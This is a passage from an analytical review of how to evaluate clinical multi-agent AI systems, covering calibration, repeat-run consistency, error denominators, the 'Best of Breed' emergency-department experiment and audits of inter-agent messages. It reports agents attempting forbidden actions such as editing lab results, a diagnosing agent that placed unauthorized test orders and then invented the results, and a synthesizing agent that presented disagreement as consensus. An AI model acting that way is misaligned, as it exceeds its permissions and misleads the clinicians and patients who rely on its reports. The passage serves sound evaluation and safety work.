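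Qiu and colleagues report a "strong correlation with human experts (κ=0.760)". Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect, but they don't specify which judgement this value covers. The results for the separate steps are easier to interpret. TBFact extracted claims correctly 99.9% of the time and matched the annotators in 88% of decisions about whether a text supported a claim. Its importance ratings matched theirs exactly in only 66% of cases in Qiu and colleagues' post and 60% in the paper, but were within one level in 93% of cases in both. Its overall score had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the annotators' score, depending on the statistic. The annotators had trained as medical scribes, so the study doesn't establish that oncologists would agree.

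The score also leaves out some of the information that clinicians used. Blondeel and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the facts in the tumor board transcripts, including a patient's fatigue during chemotherapy, because the available records didn't contain them. Excluding these facts is fair to the agent, which had no access to them, but the same rule would exclude the man's blood thinner if he mentioned it aloud and nobody wrote it down.

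Precision was only 0.45 because the agent produced 4,322 claims, while the references contained 1,573. Most of the surplus seems to have been added detail, since the patients' notes supported 96.3% of the agent's claims. Even so, a summary with almost three times as many claims could make it harder for the diagnosing agent to find the one it needs.

Unsupported additions should be scored separately. In the vendor micro1's benchmark on pathology reports, GPT-6 Astra incurred a penalty in 8.2% of judged cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 29.8%. The largest category of penalty criteria covered diagnoses, classifications or recommendations that the report didn't support. This is a company's own test and needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that current models differ a lot in how often they make such additions.

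### Calibration and permissions

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted conditions occur. Among 200 patients to whom the diagnosing agent gives a 5% risk of mesenteric ischaemia, about 10 should have it. If 20 do, the agent underestimates the risk.

Calibration matters more when the hospital uses the agent's own estimates to decide which patients a doctor sees. If the system may discharge anyone with a risk below 1%, its estimates have to be accurate in that range, not just around 50%. Testing this takes many patients. If none of 300 patients below the threshold has the condition, the true rate could still be about 1%. An agent that gives everyone the average risk is also well calibrated overall, but it doesn't distinguish a patient with a clot from one with a stomach bug. Ahn includes calibration in a list of what to evaluate, but neither PhysicianBench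 nor TBFact scores it.

The evaluator should also test whether each agent keeps to its role and permissions. *TumorBoard* (2026), a design for a multi-agent system in brain cancer care, lets agents propose facts derived from the record but not modify the source evidence. In the emergency department, the information-gathering agent is allowed to take a history but not to give advice. To test this limit, the evaluator could have a simulated patient ask whether he can go home, and count how often the agent answers instead of passing the question on.

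Attempts at forbidden actions matter even when they fail. If the interpreting agent tries to change a laboratory result in 12 of 1,000 cases and the software refuses every time, no harm follows, but the hospital is relying entirely on the software. A later change to the permissions could allow such attempts to succeed. The evaluator could also put another patient's blood results in the file to see whether the agent notices. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Klang and colleagues in which clinical agents acted without noticing patient identity errors.

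### Consistency over repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can give different answers to identical inputs. Suppose that the interpreting agent reads the man's blood results correctly 95% of the time and that its runs are independent. The probability that it is right in all of five runs is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) calls the general measure pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, and cautions that runs often depart from independence.

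In PhysicianBench, for example, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks per run and succeeded three times out of three on 28.0% of all tasks. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 10%. The difference is probably because the model could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

If an agent with 95% accuracy across many patients is run five times on each, it could be right every time for anywhere between 77% and 95% of them. The figure is 77% if errors are independent between runs, and 95% if the agent always fails on the same 5% of patients. The average risk from a single run is 5% either way, but the remedies differ. Running the agent three times and taking the majority answer would cut independent errors from 5% to about 0.7%, but would not reduce fixed errors. Fixed errors are easier to find, since they recur whenever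 someone tests the same case.

Comparing only pass or fail results across repeated runs can miss changes in what the agent does. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders. They tested two small open models at two temperature settings each (temperature controls how random the output is). At the higher setting, the larger model placed an order in at least one run for 43 tasks, and the set of orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not others. In 28, the runs that placed an order differed in clinical content, such as the dose or the test code. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave the same pass or fail verdict on all five runs.

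Nearly all of those unchanging verdicts were failures, and no task passed every time while its clinical content changed. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, which is less worrying than if they had passed. The researchers don't expect the rates to apply to other models, but the method should transfer. It suits reduced oversight because it examines what the agent would do to the patient.

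Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. In the same study, the models gave identical replies at zero when they ran alone, but their replies sometimes differed when the server was also handling other requests, as a hospital's server would be. Clearer instructions may help more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous tasks reduced the consistency of tool parameters by 28% compared with structured ones, a stronger effect than the choice of model. The agents' wording almost never matched exactly, even when they used the same tools in the same order, so an evaluator should compare their actions rather than their text.

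### Counting errors or counting patients

An error rate depends on its denominator, so safeguards can filter out most hallucinations and still leave many clinical scenarios affected. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but about 30% of scenarios were still affected.

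They tested three versions of OpenManus, an open-source agent system, on simulated consultations from AgentClinic. They looked for two kinds of hallucination: the agent assumed an answer that the patient never gave, or it made up a test result. In the emergency department, an agent might ask the man whether he takes his blood thinner and carry on as if he had said yes. A hallucination counted as blocked if the agent didn't treat it as fact in what it told the patient. MedAssist is a version with a physician-assistant prompt, and MedAssist_Tool is a further version that encourages the use of tools. The block rates below follow from the paper's counts:

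| Version and source of cases | Hallucinations | Blocked | Scenarios affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, exam questions | 728 | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| MedAssist, exam questions | 512 | 77.9% | 43.5% |
| MedAssist_Tool, exam questions | 461 | 79.6% | 36.0% |
| Original, hospital records | 788 | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| MedAssist, hospital records | 520 | 84.6% | 30.0% |
| MedAssist_Tool, hospital records | 525 | 85.1% | 33.5% |

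The 89.9% figure compares the 1,516 hallucinations that the original version produced with the 155 that remained unblocked in MedAssist_Tool, so it reflects both better filtering and a fall in the number produced. No version blocked 89.9% of the hallucinations it produced. The 155 is also doubtful, because the counts for the two sets of cases leave 94 and 78 unblocked, a total of 172.

The last two rows show how the denominator can change the ranking. MedAssist_Tool blocked a slightly larger share of hallucinations than MedAssist and let through 78 instead of 80, but those 78 affected 67 patients, compared with 60 for MedAssist. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a hospital that compared only block rates would choose the version that affected more patients.

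The same reasoning makes the 94% for TBFact less reassuring. The references contained 816 high-importance facts, about 11 or 12 per patient. If the missing 6% were spread at random, roughly half of the patients would have a summary that lacked at least one high-importance fact. The share of patients with at least one serious error is the better main figure for decisions about oversight. The error rate per claim or per tool call is more useful to the developer who has to fix the agent.

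Neither rate measures harm. Liu, Carrero and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between affected and unaffected scenarios, and suggest that some hallucinations may have led the agent to gather more information. That is possible, but the best version was right in only 60.3% of the exam cases and 27.5% of the hospital ones, so wrong diagnoses had many other causes. The benchmark also didn't score how a made-up test result might affect treatment.

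### Uses and limits of agent-level tests

Agent-level tests are most useful when something has gone wrong. If the system sends home a patient who needed a scan, the evaluator can give the diagnosing agent a correct history and see whether it now orders the scan. If it does, the fault lies earlier in the chain.

They are also a quick way to check a replacement model, if the evaluator compares it with the old one case by case. A new model that raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on 1,000 cases may have fixed 30 and broken 20, and someone should review the 20. A newer model may also be no better than the old one. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3% of the PhysicianBench tasks and its predecessor 31.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. Changing how a hospital runs the same model can also affect its behavior. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran their smaller model with its numbers stored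 at higher precision, tasks whose runs sent orders to different addresses fell from 8 of 20 to none of 22, but tasks in which some runs placed no order rose from 4 of 20 to 12 of 22.

A third use of these measurements is to set minimum standards. A hospital could require the information-gathering agent to report every current or recently stopped blood thinner in 300 test cases, and to make no attempt to exceed its permissions. The hospital should set a separate limit for each measure, because averaging the scores could hide poor compliance with permissions behind a high score for reporting facts.

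Agents that pass such tests may still be unsafe together. A test with fixed inputs can't show whether the diagnosing agent will use a fact that the information-gathering agent reported correctly, whether one agent's mistake will mislead the next, or whether a doctor would have caught that mistake. Choosing the best-scoring agent for each role also doesn't guarantee the best team.

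## How agent scores relate to system performance

The obvious way to predict how a team will perform is to multiply its agents' scores. Suppose that a case passes through five steps, each right 98% of the time, that the errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the result. The system is then right in

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or 90.4% of cases. With twenty steps it is right in 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668, or 66.8%. Twenty steps need not mean twenty agents, because a single agent that asks a patient ten questions and requests four tests has already taken fourteen. Each step would look excellent in an agent-level test, yet the system would fail one patient in three.

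### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real systems rarely meet these conditions, because a later agent can correct an earlier error, as when the diagnosing agent orders the right scan for the man with abdominal pain without knowing about his blood thinner. For two agents in a row, the share of cases that end correctly is

(1 − u)·a + u·b

where u is the share of cases in which the first agent passes on an error, a is how often the second agent is right when its input is correct, and b is how often it is right when its input is wrong. Multiplying the scores assumes that b is zero. If u is 10% and a is 95%, the multiplied figure is 85.5%, but with b at 60% the system is right in 91.5% of cases. An agent-level test with correct inputs measures a and provides no information about b. To estimate b, an evaluator has to give the second agent inputs that contain the first agent's real mistakes.

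One omission can also lead to several errors. A diagnosing agent that lacks a scan report may make one up, and the invented report can then justify sending the patient home and cancelling his follow-up. Both decisions would look reasonable to anyone who believed the report.

Agents can share errors, especially if they run on the same model. As with repeated runs of one agent, errors that fall on the same patients affect fewer cases. If all five steps fail for the same 2% of patients, the system is right 98% of the time, compared with 90.4% if the steps fail independently. But a checking agent can't catch an error it shares with the agent it checks, such as when both overlook that a patient's blood thinner was stopped.

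### The Best of Breed experiment

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether combining the best agent for each role produces the best team. They used records of 2,400 real patients who came to the emergency department of one Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers used 20 cases to write prompts, 1,190 to choose agents and 1,190 for the final test.

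The work had three parts: requesting examinations, blood tests and scans; labelling each blood result as high, normal or low; and ranking the possible diagnoses. Eight models first did all three parts alone on the development cases, and Bedi and colleagues picked a winner for each part:

- GPT-4o became the information-gathering agent. It had the highest ratio of coverage (the share of guideline-recommended categories of test from which it requested at least one item) to the number of tests requested. To be eligible, a model needed a coverage above 0.5.
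- GPT-4.1 became the interpreting agent because it labelled 85.4% of blood results correctly.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash became the diagnosing agent because its first-ranked diagnosis was right in 78% of cases.

Together, these three made up the "Best of Breed" system. The final test compared 34 systems, of which 8 were single agents and 26, including Best of Breed, were multi-agent. Best of Breed came 24th of the 26 in diagnostic accuracy. The table sets it beside the most accurate multi-agent system:

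| | Best of Breed | Top multi-agent system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathers information | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Interprets blood results | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| First diagnosis correct | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Cases with invented test results | 165 (13.87%) | 5 (0.42%) |
| Cases with unauthorized test orders | 165 (13.87%) | 9 (0.76%) |
| Cases with too little information gathered | 84 (7.06%) | 23 (1.93%) |

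The top system was 9.75 percentage points more accurate than Best of Breed (95% confidence interval 7.11 to 12.38). In 174 cases the top system was right and Best of Breed was wrong, and the overall scores imply about 58 cases where the reverse was true. Of the 174 failures, 81 involved invented test results and 63 involved too little information. The diagnosing agent was not allowed to order tests, but when it lacked information it tried to order them anyway and then made up the results.

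Across all the systems, the coverage-to-test ratio did not correlate significantly with diagnostic accuracy (Spearman's rho −0.057, P = 0.748). Bedi and colleagues conclude that the problem is poor compatibility between agents rather than weakness in any of them. They suggest that models from different developers have different "communication styles", so information gets lost or misread at the handoffs. Systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with about 74 to 75% for the others, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

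### Were they really the best agents?

Two of the three agents in the experiment were probably not the best for their roles, so the experiment doesn't establish that good agents work badly together. It is still often a good argument for testing whole systems.

The gathering score rewarded ordering fewer tests. An agent that covers half of the recommended categories with four tests scores 0.125, while one that covers 80% with eight tests scores only 0.10. In Best of Breed, GPT-4o requested an average of 1.7 blood tests per patient, compared with about 4.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the top system. GPT-4o's coverage fell from 0.64 on the development cases to 0.46 when it worked in the team, below the minimum that Bedi and colleagues had set for choosing it. Ordering fewer tests did save money, with blood tests costing about $14 per patient instead of $50.

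The multi-agent systems' accuracy depended on which model gathered the information. The seven systems that used GPT-4o for this task scored between 67.4% and 71.9%, the four that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 73.2% and 76.2%, and the three that used Gemini 2.0 Flash between 75.9% and 77.4%. All seven GPT-4o systems scored lower than the others, whichever models they used for the remaining tasks.

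Gemini 2.0 Flash, the diagnosing agent, earned its 78% using information it had gathered itself, so the figure reflects both its gathering and its diagnosing. An agent-level test would have given every model the same completed history and results. In the final test, teams with GPT-4o diagnosing beat teams with Gemini diagnosing for all four gathering agents that worked with both. The most likely explanation is that Gemini did well alone because it collected more information, and Best of Breed then assigned the collecting to a different model.

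The size of the gap is also uncertain. Bedi and colleagues compared Best of Breed with the best of 25 other systems on the same test cases, and the top score in such a comparison usually reflects some luck. The median score of those 25 systems was 73.2%, about 5.5 points above Best of Breed, whereas the top system was 10 points above it. Only one Best of Breed system was tested, so it is unknown how other selection rules would have performed. The lack of correlation is uncertain too, because 34 systems that share many of the same agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even if the systems were independent, the 95% confidence interval for rho would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.3.

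The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may invent fewer results, but nobody seems to have published a replication with 2026 models.

Two findings hold despite all of this. First, a hospital that bought the top-scoring agent for each task would have ended up with nearly the worst team available, because the scores didn't measure what the next agent needed. Second, the diagnosing agent invented results when another agent had left something out. The difference between the two teams counted, 165 cases against 5, is far too large to be chance. Bedi and colleagues did not count failures for the other 24 teams, which might fall anywhere between or beyond those figures. A test that gives the diagnosing agent complete inputs would never have revealed this behaviour. At A3, where no doctor approves the individual case, the man with abdominal pain could be sent home because of a normal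 result from a CT scan that was never done.

### Swapping models role by role

To separate a weak agent from a bad fit, an evaluator can swap models in and out of each role and test every combination. With two roles and two models for each, there are four teams. S₀₀ is the score with the current agent in both roles, S₁₀ the score with a new gathering agent only, S₀₁ with a new diagnosing agent only, and S₁₁ with both. The interaction is

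S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀

It measures how far the new pair departs from what the two separate replacements would predict. All the percentages in this table are invented:

| Team | Score | One weak agent | Bad fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both current | S₀₀ | 76% | 76% |
| New gathering agent | S₁₀ | 68% | 75% |
| New diagnosing agent | S₀₁ | 78% | 77% |
| Both new | S₁₁ | 70% | 66% |
| Interaction | | 0 points | −10 points |

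In the "weak agent" column, the new gathering agent lowers the score by eight points whichever diagnosing agent it works with, so the hospital should replace it. In the "bad fit" column, each new agent works well enough with a current partner, but together they score ten points lower than expected from their separate effects. Replacing either one would fix most of the problem, and changing the notes passed between them might too.

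The published results of Bedi and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. The team with Gemini 2.0 Flash both gathering information and diagnosing scored 75.9%. Best of Breed, with GPT-4o gathering and Gemini diagnosing, scored 67.7%. Gemini gathering with GPT-4o diagnosing scored 77.3%, and GPT-4o in both roles scored 71.0%. The interaction is about +1.9 points, so the all-GPT-4o team did slightly better than expected from the separate effects of changing each agent. Using GPT-4o instead of Gemini to gather information lowered the score by 8.2 points when Gemini diagnosed and by 6.3 when GPT-4o did. Weak gathering therefore seems to explain most of the failure, and poor fit between the agents at most a small part. The calculation is rough because the interpreting agent also differed between teams. An interaction of this size could also easily be due to chance.

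A proper swap experiment would keep the interpreting agent, prompts, orchestrator and patients the same in all four teams. It would need about twice as many cases as a comparison of two systems to reach the same precision, because it combines four uncertain scores instead of two. Eight models in three roles make 512 possible teams, and Bedi and colleagues cited this burden as the reason for testing only some of them. When information flows in one direction, an evaluator can save work by recording each gathering agent's output once and replaying it to every diagnosing agent. Converting those outputs to a standard format and repeating the test would show whether the format caused the bad fit. The evaluator should also calculate the interaction for invented results and missed emergencies, because two agents can fit well on average accuracy and still produce a rare, dangerous failure together.

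Rotating all the models at once is less informative because several roles change each time. *AIVV* (2026), which describes a team of agents for checking faults in autonomous machines, rotated its models through the roles in a fixed cycle. Success in validating failures fell from 100% with the best assignment to between 44% and 56% in most rotations, and the agents often produced badly formatted output. One rotation still reached 93.3%, apparently because a capable model kept the role that analyses failures. This suggests that one demanding role, rather than general incompatibility, explains the drop, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

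*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) has a more complete design, covering all 32 combinations of five components, but it tests a single agent on general-knowledge questions. With a small Llama model, tool use alone achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.233 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.177 for all five components together. The original single run had overestimated the score for tool use alone, at 0.284. Swap experiments on clinical teams need the same repetition to avoid such errors.

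There is some evidence from outside medicine of real incompatibility between models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested mixed-model teams on a web-research benchmark of 100 tasks. A Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator directing GPT-5 agents solved 17% of the tasks. The paper's figures imply that the same layout solved 37% with Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout and 34% with GPT-5 throughout, so both models did adequately in same-model teams but badly in this pairing. The paper doesn't report the reverse pairing, which would have had to solve 54% of the tasks for there to be no interaction between the choice of orchestrator and the choice of agents. The result still needs repeating, because the paper gives two different scores for another of its same-model teams, and most of its other mixed teams combined a strong model with a weak one.

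### A single agent with the same budget

A team of agents also has to outperform a single agent that does everything. The comparison is fair only if the single agent can use as much computation. Three agents that each write two messages make six model calls, and a single agent could use six calls to answer the question six times and take a vote. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, notes that medical studies have shown that multi-agent systems are feasible, but not that interaction between the agents causes the gains. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains are uneven and sometimes disappear once researchers account for cost and consistency.

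Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out how many answers the single agent should get. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the messages that the others wrote in the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as

KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 6 + 3 = 9 answers. With a long patient record, the model reads far more than it writes, r is close to zero, and the figure is nearer six.

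Exact matching of resource budgets is rarely possible, so one proposed rule allows for unequal budgets. Under this rule, a researcher may credit a team of agents with a gain over a single-agent baseline only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the team. If a single agent performs at least as well as the team while using no more resources, the result counts against the team.

An audit of nine studies suggests that whether a team beats a single agent often depends on the baseline. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single agent that answered once, 53 became ties or losses when the single agent could answer several times. Against these stronger baselines, or ones with matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated reached 71.5%, and a simple vote among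 five answers reached 74.7% with less computing than the debate. The ninth study, which had a different type of baseline, favoured teams.

A small study of medical treatment advice found no clear benefit from using a team of AI agents instead of one. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on four written cases of patients with several conditions whose treatments conflicted. Each model worked in three ways: as a general practitioner (GP) who answered directly, as a GP who first listed goals and conflicts, and as a GP who could also convene AI specialists for up to five rounds of discussion. Wu and colleagues compared the plans with clinicians' reference solutions and concluded that the GP who listed goals and conflicts but worked alone did as well as the team.

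The detailed results are slightly more favourable to teams. In one case, a patient needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a heart stent, and the models had to plan how to manage his anti-clotting drugs. Three of the four models gave more complete plans as a team than as a single agent. With Mistral, the score rose from 3 to 5.5 out of 6 recommended actions. However, four cases are too few to generalize from, and the paper doesn't report matching the computing budgets of teams and single agents. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the three cases without a clear advantage still count against the team, assuming its extra discussion used more computing. The stent case can't count in the team's favour, because a single agent might have improved just as much with the same extra computing.

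In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, single agents usually cost more to run than teams, so the comparison doesn't favour teams in the same way. Their results for eight models, each working alone and then in all three roles, show how unpredictable the effect of dividing the work can be:

| Model | One agent | Three agents | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 77.0% | +13.5 |
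| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1% | 75.0% | +3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 74.3% | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.9% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0% | 72.4% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 71.0% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 54.0% | −20.0 |

Half of the models improved and half got worse. Working alone, o3-mini had requested almost no tests, so its large gain probably comes from having an agent whose only job was to request them. That is a real advantage of the team, although a better prompt might have achieved it too. There is also reason to be cautious about the data, because o3-mini working alone reached 63.5% from the patients' histories with hardly any tests, only about four points below Best of Breed.

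Teams have good theoretical reasons to do better in some situations. If every agent reads the same record, discussion can't add information about the patient, although it may help the agents use what they have. Agents can add information only when they hold different evidence, as when one has talked to the patient and another has seen his scan, and they still have to pass it on and use it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, the debating agents scored lower than random guessing among four options would. An audit of the agents' messages could show how they lose such evidence in discussion.

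A team may also help when one agent has too much to read. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same reasoning budget, and predicted that teams would become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), which used hospital records to predict which patients would die, partly supports this prediction. Adding retrieved medical literature to a single agent's prompt lowered its F1 score from 58.3 to 37.7. In the team, which split the reading among several roles, the same literature changed the score only slightly, from 51.3 to 54.4.

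An agent-level test of the retrieval component would therefore have been misleading about the team. But the plain single agent scored 58.3 on this measure, still higher than the team. A fair baseline is the best single agent the developer can build, rather than one given the same excess text as the team.

### Error amplification by architecture

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison of team layouts so far, testing 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. None of the six benchmarks is medical. The layouts were a single agent and four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs the system simply joins, agents under an orchestrator (centralized), agents of equal rank that debate (decentralized), and a hybrid of the last two. The researchers gave every layout the same tools and prompts and tried to match the computing budgets, but the teams took up to six times as many turns.

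Whether teams did better than a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research different sources in parallel, centralized teams did 80.8% better in relative terms. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A clinical workflow contains both kinds of work. Several agents could search the man's records at once, but the decision to give him contrast dye has to wait for a blood result that shows his kidney function.

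In the paper, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be multipliers of risk, so they don't mean that an error rate of 2% would become 34% with independent agents.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple proof. If each of n agents fails independently with probability p, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the system fails with probability

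1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

so it fails at most n times as often as one agent. An orchestrator that detects a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n(1 − d). Kim and colleagues used three independent agents, so under these assumptions the most that the failure rate could rise is threefold.

The 17.2 is a "trace-level" figure, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. For task failure rates, Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates are 46.6% for single agents and 37.0% for independent ones, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. The ratios for the other three layouts are close to 1. In the statistical model that predicts performance, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own (P = 0.658).

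There is better evidence that checking helps. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, whereas independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralized teams left out previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Omitting the man's blood thinner would be this kind of error. Yet even with fewer factual errors, centralized teams completed no more tasks overall than single agents did.

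Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of tasks. They describe this as their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that description suggests. After they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the term for the single agent's success rate remained significant, but it mostly reflects that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The term for diminishing returns did not remain significant (P = 0.105). The results of Bedi and colleagues are compatible with such a ceiling, since their single agents were mostly right in over 70% of cases and teams gained little, but Bedi and colleagues did not test for one.

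The rankings of layouts also do not carry over reliably to newer models. Kim and colleagues repeated the web-research benchmark with three models they had not used to build their predictions. Independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% compared with 45%), but better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% compared with 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% compared with 34%). The statistical model predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. These models are no longer the latest, so a hospital that replaces the model behind its agents should repeat the comparison of layouts, including the single agent, on its own cases.

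## Auditing what agents pass to one another

When Bedi and colleagues went through the Best of Breed team's failed cases, they discovered that its diagnosing agent was making up test results, which the team's accuracy score had not shown. An audit of the exchanges between agents makes this kind of review systematic. The evaluator logs every message, checks the messages at fixed points for known kinds of failure, and looks for the step where each failure began.

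Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built an audit of this kind, MedAgentAudit, and describe it in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. False consensus is agreement among agents that does not come from independent checking of the evidence. The researchers revised the paper in 2026, changing figures that other papers quote from the first version. For example, *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites the paper for the finding that systems suppressed correct minority opinions in 24–38% of cases, but the revised figure is 5.11%.

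### How the audit works

The audit starts with a log. For the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain, it would contain his answers on the tablet, the information-gathering agent's notes, the interpreting agent's findings, every tool call, and the diagnosing agent's ranking. It should also contain the exact text each agent received, because the connecting software may shorten a long note before passing it on.

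The evaluator then needs a list of failures to look for. Zhu and colleagues generated 3,600 logs from six medical multi-agent systems. They used GPT-5.2 to propose error labels for 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts merged these labels into ten failure modes. Two experts then annotated another 360 logs and found no failures outside the ten. They agreed fairly well (average kappa 0.76). The list is therefore based on 1,080 of the 3,600 logs, and experts did not read most of those 1,080 in full.

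The researchers then placed probes at fixed steps of each run. A probe is a yes-or-no question that a separate AI auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, answers, giving its reason. After an agent's first analysis, the auditor compares the agent's observations with the original case. After a discussion step, it checks whether the agent added anything or ignored a contradiction. After a synthesis, in which one agent combines the others' opinions, it checks how that agent chose between them. The auditor's answers never go back to the agents, so the system runs as it would without an audit.

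Some probes apply only to certain systems. In ReConcile, for example, the agents vote and the software counts the votes, so no agent writes a synthesis for the auditor to examine.

Finally, the evaluator traces each failure to the first step where it appears. In one case about a pathology image, an agent picked the right answer but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose the wrong answer. An evaluator can use the log to trace the wrong diagnosis to the first reading of the image, which a test of the final answer alone would miss.

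### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues audited 14,400 cases. These came from 600 multiple-choice questions, each of which they ran with four models in all six systems. Half of the questions were text, from medical exams and research abstracts, and half came with a pathology or radiology image. The main results were:

| Failure | Cases flagged | What the auditor looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
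| Repetition of initial views | 98.42% | An agent restates a view without new evidence or a new check |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | The synthesis accepts a claim because of who made it |
| Unsupported observation | 16.63% | An agent reports something that the text or image contradicts |
| Suppression of a correct minority view | 5.11% | The synthesis or decision adopts a wrong majority answer over a right minority one |

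The percentages are averages over very different conditions. On text questions, the auditor flagged authority bias in about 3% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34% with Qwen-3, a much smaller model. On image questions, it flagged the bias in about 23% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 64% with GLM-4.6V. None of these is among the latest models, so a hospital should not use the 28.76% figure as an estimate for its own system.

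Authority bias also seemed to grow as the discussion went on. The auditor flagged it in 35.30% of syntheses in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the synthesizing agent increasingly treats earlier discussion as established fact.

That may be right, but the three percentages describe different sets of cases. They come from 4,802, 310 and 96 syntheses, nearly all of them in two of the six systems. A case went to another round only if the agents hadn't reached consensus, so the third-round cases were probably harder from the start. The rise also appears within individual datasets, so a change in the mix of datasets can't fully explain it, but a change in difficulty might. A fairer comparison would calculate the rate in each round for only the 96 cases that reached the third.

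### Which failures harm patients

Repetition alone isn't a useful warning of harm, because it occurred in nearly every case and the systems still answered about 73% of questions correctly. If three agents correctly identify a blocked artery and two of them just repeat the first one's reasoning, the repetition doesn't harm the patient. The case-level figure also overstates how common repetition was, because a single repetitive message is enough to count the whole case. The rate per audited step was 86.89%.

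Repetition matters when a hospital treats agreement between agents as a second opinion. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and their answer is right only 80% of the time. A hospital that assumed independent errors and let the system act without a doctor whenever the agents agreed would expect one error in 65 such cases, but the rate would be one in five if the agents always made the same errors.

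The systems in the audit were probably closer to the second situation, because every agent in a team ran on the same model. In one case, three "specialist" agents chose the same wrong answer to a question about cancer staging but justified it with incompatible rules. The synthesizing agent described the differences as terminology and reported agreement.

Authority bias is harder to judge. If the man's CT scan is difficult to read, it makes sense for a human team to give the radiologist's opinion more weight. But a "radiologist" agent that runs on the same model as the other agents has a different prompt, not a radiologist's training, so its title is weak evidence. Some flagged cases may reflect poor documentation rather than bias. On image questions, the auditor is instructed to mark a synthesis as biased if it adopts a description of the image without showing that the agent checked the image.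 An agent that checked but didn't say so could therefore fail.

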